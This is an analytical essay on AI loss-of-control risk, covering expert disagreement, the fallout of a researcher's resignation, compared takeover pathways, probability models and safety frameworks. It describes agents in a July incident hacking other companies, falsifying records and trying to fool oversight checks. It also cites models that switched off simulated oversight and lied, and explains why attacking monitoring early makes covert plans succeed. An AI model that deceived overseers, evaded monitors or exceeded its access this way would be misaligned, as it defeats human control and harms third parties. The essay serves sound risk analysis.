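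More discussion doesn't seem to resolve these disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports on a debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants spent weeks reading and debating, but neither side moved much towards the other.

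The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was METR or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected that learning whether this happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or one percentage point.

The July attack met part of this test. The agents broke into another company's computers but never copied their own models out of OpenAI. The result the participants were waiting for therefore seems closer than in 2024, but the attack did not settle the question.

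The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and worriers 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. Many sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to adapt, and wanted strong evidence before predicting something with no precedent.

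Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts also knew the least about such ideas.

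This doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Thorstad, who knows instrumental convergence better than almost anyone, gave the lowest risk estimate of Carlsmith's 12 reviewers. Social circles may also influence people's views. Carlsmith admits that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

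The newer study by Amadori and colleagues, who work at ControlAI and Conjecture, compares experts' public statements. It finds that people who expect one country to dominate the world with AI and people who expect extinction often agree about how powerful AI will become. They disagree mainly about whether anyone will learn to control it in time. The study also lists individual estimates of the risk of extinction, from 0% for Yann LeCun to over 95% for Yudkowsky. These are hard to compare because people interpret the question differently. Amodei's 10–25%, for example, includes deliberate misuse.

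### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

The disagreement reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of helping to train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

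Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that two of his former colleagues publicly agreed about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, said employees in more senior positions tended to be more worried.

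Hubinger's figure is similar to Carlsmith's later estimate, but it is a much stronger claim. Carlsmith's "more than 10%" covers permanent disempowerment by 2070, which people might survive. Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human, by a date more than 30 years earlier.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of AI system, an agent that has hacking tools, uses a language model without its usual safeguards, has few limits on what it can do, and can work for days without supervision. Ordinary coding agents rarely cause serious trouble, he says, citing an OpenAI check of tens of millions of records of their work that found no high-severity incidents. He thinks AI companies could stop developing the dangerous kind and lose almost none of their expected revenue. He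 also doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, but thinks they could still do a great deal of harm.

Newport's description fits the July attack well. In Carlsmith's terms, he mainly disputes incentives, since he thinks companies have no good commercial reason to build these agents. His argument is more convincing for hacking tools and missing safeguards than for long periods of unsupervised work, because customers will pay for an agent that can finish several days of programming or research without help, and companies want such agents for their own research. OpenAI also removed safeguards in July to test what its models could do. Ending such tests would remove one danger, but people would know less about others.

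Others complained that Coxon had given no details. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon had named no project that someone could stop, shared no evidence of negligence and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz feared that such general warnings would increase public anxiety and lead to terrible policy. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Some critics suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their value. That motive is less likely for Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares when he left.

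These complaints combine two demands. An accusation that a company has been negligent needs documents or examples, and Coxon provided none. A warning about future technology can't come with that kind of proof, but it can explain how the harm would happen. Without such an explanation, nobody can tell which new evidence should raise or lower a 10% estimate. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is more useful than his percentage, because it bears directly on how hard alignment is. If Anthropic later publishes a plan, other researchers can assess whether it would work.

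## What the pathways share and where they differ

An objection to one premise weakens the whole case for worry only if many pathways rely on that premise. The table shows what each of the eight cases requires. Sotala's scenarios have no row because they resemble several of the others.

| Case | Outcome claimed | Capabilities needed | Is one decisive? | Must AI want power? | Must AI systems cooperate? | Dependence on people | Speed |
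|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky's superintelligence | Takeover, probably extinction | Superhuman invention and planning | Yes, superintelligence | Yes | No, one is enough | Ends once its machines can build more machines | Sudden, after secret preparation |
| Karnofsky's copies | Takeover | Everything a remote worker can do | No | Yes | Yes, in huge numbers | Needs human allies or a safe base until it has robots | Slow preparation, quick revolt |
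| Clymer's story | Takeover with few survivors | AI research, hacking, deception, biology, robots | No | Yes | Yes, but they are copies of one system | Lasts until robots replace the survivors | About two years to defeat people |
| *AI 2027* | Takeover, then extinction | AI research, deception, advising leaders, robots | No | Yes | Yes, across two countries | Lasts until robots replace workers | About three years |
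| RAND's study | Extinction | Control of weapons or factories, deception, self-maintenance | No | Not necessarily, but it must aim at extinction | No | Must end before the last people die | Differs by method |
| The July attack | Break-ins that people stopped | Hacking, planning, persistence | No | No, the agents were trying to pass a test | Yes, about 700 of them | Complete, since OpenAI ran the models | Five days |
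| Amodei's forecast | Lasting control of the internet | Hacking, concealment | Perhaps for the internet, but not for a takeover | No | Yes, a large group | Needs power and hardware that people maintain | Possible in 6 to 12 months |
| Gradual loss of control | Permanent disempowerment or collapse | Ordinary competence at most jobs | No | No | No | Shrinks as AI replaces workers | Years or decades |

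Only Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument depends on a decisive capability. The July attack is the only case that has happened, and its outcome was by far the mildest.

### Which premises the cases share

The first four cases require AI systems to seek power. In RAND's study, a system needs a hostile goal, which could be destruction rather than power. Strong evidence that AI systems won't seek power would therefore rule out most of the takeover pathways, but not gradual loss of control.

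The motive to undermine human control could also come from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that someone might design or instruct an AI system to do this, out of malice or because they think people should have less control over AI. Some users who become emotionally attached to an AI system might try to remove its restrictions for ethical reasons. Nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether the people who have them could direct a very capable system.

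All eight cases require AI systems to have, or be able to get, enough access to do harm. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have the resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They argue that malfunctions would happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, so a society in this state would never be completely safe. The access requirement is partly true by definition, because a system that couldn't cause a loss of control wouldn't cause one. It is still useful to identify, because people decide how much access and permission AI systems get, whereas nobody yet knows how to choose an AI system's goals reliably.

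In every case, people must also fail to stop the process in time, though for different reasons. In Clymer's story, they hardly notice the danger. In *AI 2027*, a committee sees the warning signs and votes to continue. In a gradual loss of control, people might understand the problem well but be unable to agree on a remedy.

Self-sufficiency matters in fewer cases. An AI system needs it to outlast humanity, but not to rule over people. The agents in July didn't need it either.

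### Why ten pathways may be little worse than three

Experts have imagined many routes to catastrophe. Veiga mentions weapons, deadly pathogens, manipulating governments into conflict, and disrupting food, energy and communications. Any one route would be enough, but how alarming a long list should be depends on what the routes have in common.

Suppose each of *n* pathways has a 6% chance of ending in a loss of control (the figure is invented). If the pathways are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.94ⁿ.

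Now suppose that each 6% depends on a shared premise, such as that advanced AI systems seek power. The premise has a 20% chance of being true, and if it is true, each pathway has an independent 30% chance of leading to loss of control. Each pathway's overall chance is still 6%, because 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, but the chance that at least one of n pathways leads to loss of control is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

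| Number of pathways | Total risk if they are independent | Total risk if they share a premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 17% | 13% |
| 10 | 46% | 19% |
| 100 | 99.8% | Just under 20% |

If all the pathways share a premise that is 20% likely, adding more of them can't raise the total risk above 20%. For example, if AI systems don't seek power, none of the pathways that rely on power-seeking can lead to loss of control. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for alignment difficulty sets a similar ceiling in his argument.

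This also limits how far a sceptic can lower the estimate by refuting one scenario. Ruling out one of the ten pathways would lower the total only from 19.4% to 19.2%, while halving the probability of the shared premise would lower it to 9.7%. On these numbers, better defences against pathogens would do little to reduce the risk from AI systems that seek power, though they are still worth having because people could use pathogens too.

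The ceiling is only as reliable as the estimate for the shared premise. Someone who gave that premise 90% instead of 20%, and agreed with every other number, would put the risk from ten pathways at 87% rather than 19%. Two people with these different estimates could discuss nanotechnology, hacking and disease for weeks without getting closer to agreement, because they disagree about how likely AI systems are to seek power.

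A pathway that doesn't depend on the shared premise of power-seeking can push the total above the ceiling. If gradual loss of control had an independent 6% chance, adding it to the ten pathways would raise the total from 19% to 24%. An eleventh pathway that relied on power-seeking would add less than a fifth of a percentage point. A different kind of pathway therefore deserves far more attention in estimating the overall risk than another version of a familiar one.

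Real pathways are only partly independent, and they rest on more than one premise. They can also fail or succeed together because the technology is similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a few models underlie AI products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can appear in all of them. Even models that companies developed separately may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

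### When combining abilities helps

A plan that combines several abilities usually has more steps than one that relies on a single ability. Suppose an AI system must complete five steps in secret, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed. If the chances are independent, all five go unnoticed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With ten steps the figure is 35%, and with twenty it is 12%.

Good security forces an attacker to take more steps. After the July attack, OpenAI redesigned its research networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

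But abilities can also support each other, so that success at one step makes the next more likely. In the five-step example, suppose that the first step disables the monitoring, which raises each later step's chance of going unnoticed to 99%. The whole plan now stays secret 0.9 × 0.99⁴, or 86%, of the time. Support of this kind is most likely in three situations:

- **One step supplies what the next one needs.** Stolen passwords give access to money, and money pays for computers.
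- **One step weakens a defence that protects against all the others.** This is why AI systems in takeover stories so often attack their own monitoring early on.
- **The same skill is useful throughout.** An AI system that can find flaws in one company's software can probably find them in another's.

Steps can also succeed together because of something the AI system didn't cause, such as poor monitoring. Suppose nobody knows how good a company's monitoring is. Each step has a 99% chance of going unnoticed if the monitoring is poor and an 81% chance if it is good. If the two are equally likely, the average is 90%, but a twenty-step plan stays secret 42% of the time, compared with 12% if each step independently had a 90% chance. Similarly, many of the agents' actions in July went unnoticed for a shared reason, which was that OpenAI's monitors weren't reading the agents' reasoning.

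A shared cause makes a long list of pathways less worrying, and a plan with many steps more believable, than they would be if the pathways or steps were independent.

People may also notice a problem without stopping it. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before the attack on Hugging Face and let testing continue. The 59% may be too low, because a plan can survive some discoveries if people dismiss them as bugs. It may also be too high, because a discovery that people take seriously would make them search for everything else.

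Some abilities interfere with each other. For example, a pathogen could kill the workers who keep an AI system's data centres running. So an AI system with six dangerous abilities isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with three.

Multiplying probabilities works best when one step leads to the next. Chin contrasts such linear risks with non-linear ones, in which small failures interact and spread. For example, a minor disruption in a tightly organised supply chain could cause a much larger collapse even though every part seemed to be working. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms fits this non-linear pattern better than it fits a five-step plan, because there is no plan to interrupt and no obvious list of steps whose probabilities could be multiplied.

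### What AI systems could do in February and in July

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control requires AI systems that have the necessary abilities, tend to use them harmfully, and work in settings that give them the opportunity. The report lists seven relevant abilities, including deception and self-copying, but doesn't present the list as complete. Systems would have to combine several of these abilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world.

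In February 2026, the report found early signs of these abilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". Most of the evidence came from laboratory tests, in which models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The July attack later provided evidence about six of the seven abilities, but little about whether agents can infer what people believe.

| Ability | Evidence in February | What the July attack added |
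|---|---|---|
| Long-term action | Agents lost track of longer tasks | Agents worked for days and passed projects on to others |
| Deception | In a test, models switched off simulated oversight and then lied about it | Agents falsified records, but rarely tried to deceive people |
| Situational awareness | Models often recognised that they were in a test | Agents knew this too, but were wrong about how OpenAI would score it |
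| Evading oversight | Models did it only in simple laboratory tests | Agents spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using |
| Persuasion | AI-written text could match human writing in experiments | Agents recruited other agents, not people |
| Self-copying | Models couldn't reliably pass identity checks to rent computers | Agents left programs on other companies' servers, but not their own models |

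The report's most outdated finding is that using several abilities together in the real world was "beyond current systems". The July agents combined hacking, planning and cooperation for five days in an attack on real companies. The report's broader conclusion still held in July, because OpenAI could end the tests and the agents had no way to keep their models running elsewhere. The agents therefore came closer to the report's conditions than earlier systems had, but did not meet all of them.

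The report's list also applies only to what it calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control. It treats passive loss of control, which comes from relying on AI too much, as a separate problem. A system could score low on deception, self-copying and evading oversight and still contribute to gradual disempowerment by being cheap and effective.

### Setting limits on one ability at a time

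Many safety rules set a separate limit for each dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has separate High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach Critical in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to receive this rating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were therefore running on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. They did so much partly because hundreds of them worked together, and a test of one model's hacking skill might not reveal what a group of agents can do.

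OpenAI does connect some of the risks in its framework. It warns that a model that is good at hacking and can carry out long plans might bypass monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. But the framework's self-copying category covers only harm that a model could cause without hacking or any of the other abilities that have thresholds, even though a real escape would probably involve hacking too.

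OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, addresses combinations of capabilities more directly. Its three tiers for loss of control are based on how independently a model can work, how well it can deceive people and whether it can evade monitoring. A model in the highest tier outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides so well that monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

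Even this framework keeps hacking and weapons in separate tiers. A model could be just below a worrying level in each and still be dangerous if it combined the two capabilities. The law encourages this separation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Including loss of control improves on testing only for weapons and hacking, but developers could still assess all four risks without asking how they interact.

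Testing every combination of abilities would be impractical. The seven abilities in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can form 120 combinations of two or more, even before accounting for how strong each ability is. The report also says that researchers don't yet understand how the abilities interact, so nobody could say with confidence which combinations should have a threshold.

Regulators and companies could instead base some rules on a model's general ability and what it can access. Since July, OpenAI has required monitoring based on how capable a model is and whether it can use tools. The company doesn't have to know in advance whether an agent will try to copy itself, hack or deceive, and a monitor can catch a combination of these behaviors that nobody had thought to test. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored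 models use. The company has also said it needs a broader approach than the current *Preparedness Framework*.

A limit on general ability would affect even more pathways. Sam Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would make Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario much less likely if every leading developer obeyed it. It would do less against Karnofsky's copies, which are individually no more capable than people. It might not slow gradual disempowerment at all, because an AI system can replace a worker without being superintelligent.
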